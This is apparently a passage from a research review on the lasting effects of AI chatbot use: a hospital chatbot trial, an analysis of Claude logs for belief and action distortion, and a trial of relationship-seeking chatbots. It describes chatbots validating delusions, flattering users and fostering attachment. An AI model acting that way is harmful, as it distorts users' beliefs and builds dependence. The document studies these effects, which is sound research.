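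People's reasons for using AI predicted more than their original group did. Participants who had used it for company or to escape their problems had more trouble controlling their use a year later (correlations of 0.51 and 0.43). Suh and colleagues had not measured this trouble at the start, so some of these people may already have had it.

### One chatbot session before seeing a doctor

Hospital records avoid some of these problems because patients don't have to answer another survey. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used such records in an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a public hospital in China. They offered a randomly chosen group of patients a chatbot to consult before the appointment, and 17% of that group used it.

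The chatbot attached warnings to about 90% of its mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 95% of the time. Doctors' decisions shifted in line with this advice. Access to the chatbot lowered the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share of visits that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%.

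Patients lost access to the chatbot after the visit. Three to six months later, the effect on prescriptions had disappeared, but visits by patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, about 60% of the original effect. The difference was marginally significant, and Chen and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. The comparison covers only patients who came back, but the two groups returned at similar rates, so selection is less likely to explain the difference. Any lasting influence was on the patients, because the doctors' habits returned to normal as soon as the experiment ended.

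Chen and colleagues suggest that patients may have kept consulting other AI tools, or that one session may have lastingly changed what they ask doctors for. The reason could also be purely medical, since one test often leads to another, for instance when a doctor wants to check a borderline result. This would keep testing rates up even if patients had forgotten the chatbot, and would explain why the effect on testing lasted when the effect on prescriptions did not.

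A survey just after the appointment gives more direct evidence of a changed attitude. Among patients who answered, 84.5% of those with access intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without. The researchers did not report asking again months later.

### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Experiments can show that an AI can distort people's beliefs, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) estimated this by analysing 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Claude models rated the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read users' messages.

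The researchers distinguish the potential for distortion from signs that it has happened. A conversation has severe potential for distortion if, for example, the chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, or the user leaves all moral judgements to the chatbot. Signs of distortion include a user adopting a conspiracy theory and writing "you've opened my eyes", or sending a message the chatbot drafted and then regretting it.

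| | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions that conflict with the user's values | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The rates vary widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs about reality.

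Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation in these logs separately, so they could not tell what happened to users afterwards. Someone who writes "you've opened my eyes" may drop the idea by the evening or believe it for years. People who come to regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot. The researchers therefore think their figures for actual distortion are probably a lower bound. They found no distorted value judgements, but do not take this as evidence that none occurred.

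The figures could also be too high. A user who agrees enthusiastically may have held the belief before opening the chat, and the study has no comparison group to show what people would have believed without the AI. The ratings are also approximate. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. New models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

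The logs match the experiments on agreeable chatbots in two respects. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by validating what users already thought, and rarely by inventing things outright. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. The low rates do not contradict the experiments on biased writing assistants, because most writers there did not notice that their opinions had shifted. A user who is unaware of a half-point shift will not mention it in a chat, so the logs would not show it.

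### What repeated use does to a single-session effect

Most laboratory effects come from one session, while a regular user may have hundreds. Repetition can strengthen an effect if each session adds to what remains of earlier ones. Suppose every use shifts a person's opinion by the same amount in the same direction, and a fixed share of the accumulated shift survives until the next use. After many uses, the total settles at

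total shift = shift per use ÷ (1 − share surviving)

If each use causes a one-point shift, the total builds up to two points when half of the accumulated shift survives until the next use, and to ten when 90% does. The shift has less time to fade between uses if someone uses AI every hour than if they use it once a month, so the same short-lived effect could matter much more for the frequent user.

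Repetition can also cancel an effect. A person who asks one assistant about a tax and later asks another with the opposite slant may return to their original opinion. Finally, an effect can fade as people get used to its cause, which psychologists call habituation.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that one effect can fade while another grows in the same people. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted some versions of the chatbot to seek a personal relationship, with humour, simulated emotion and signs of interest in the user, and others to avoid one.

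In the first session, participants rated the warm, relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage was only 4 points, as people had grown slightly tired of the warm chatbots and come to like the cold ones slightly more. A one-session experiment would have overestimated the later advantage almost threefold.

Participants grew more attached over the same weeks. Their sadness when the week's conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, so it may partly reflect that participants were about to lose access. Meanwhile, they felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a gap between liking and wanting, in which people enjoy something less but still seek it out.

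People who discussed emotional matters relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics, and the difference grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

Habituation may also be why the three-week trial of agreeable chatbots did not detect a rise in people's opinion of themselves. That trial and the deactivation experiment both suggest that AI use can make people's social lives less satisfying or lonelier, but their findings differ on how. Users of the agreeable chatbot became less satisfied with human contact, though they had about as much of it as before, whereas people who gave up AI saw others more often. The two trials compared different things, since the first varied how a chatbot behaved and the second removed AI altogether.

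Over a year, a person's self-efficacy could rise for work done with AI and fall for work done without it. Students who lose confidence because an unfamiliar tool frustrates them should regain it as they learn to use the tool, which would fit the small positive link in the diaries. But the effects of missed practice should add up over time.
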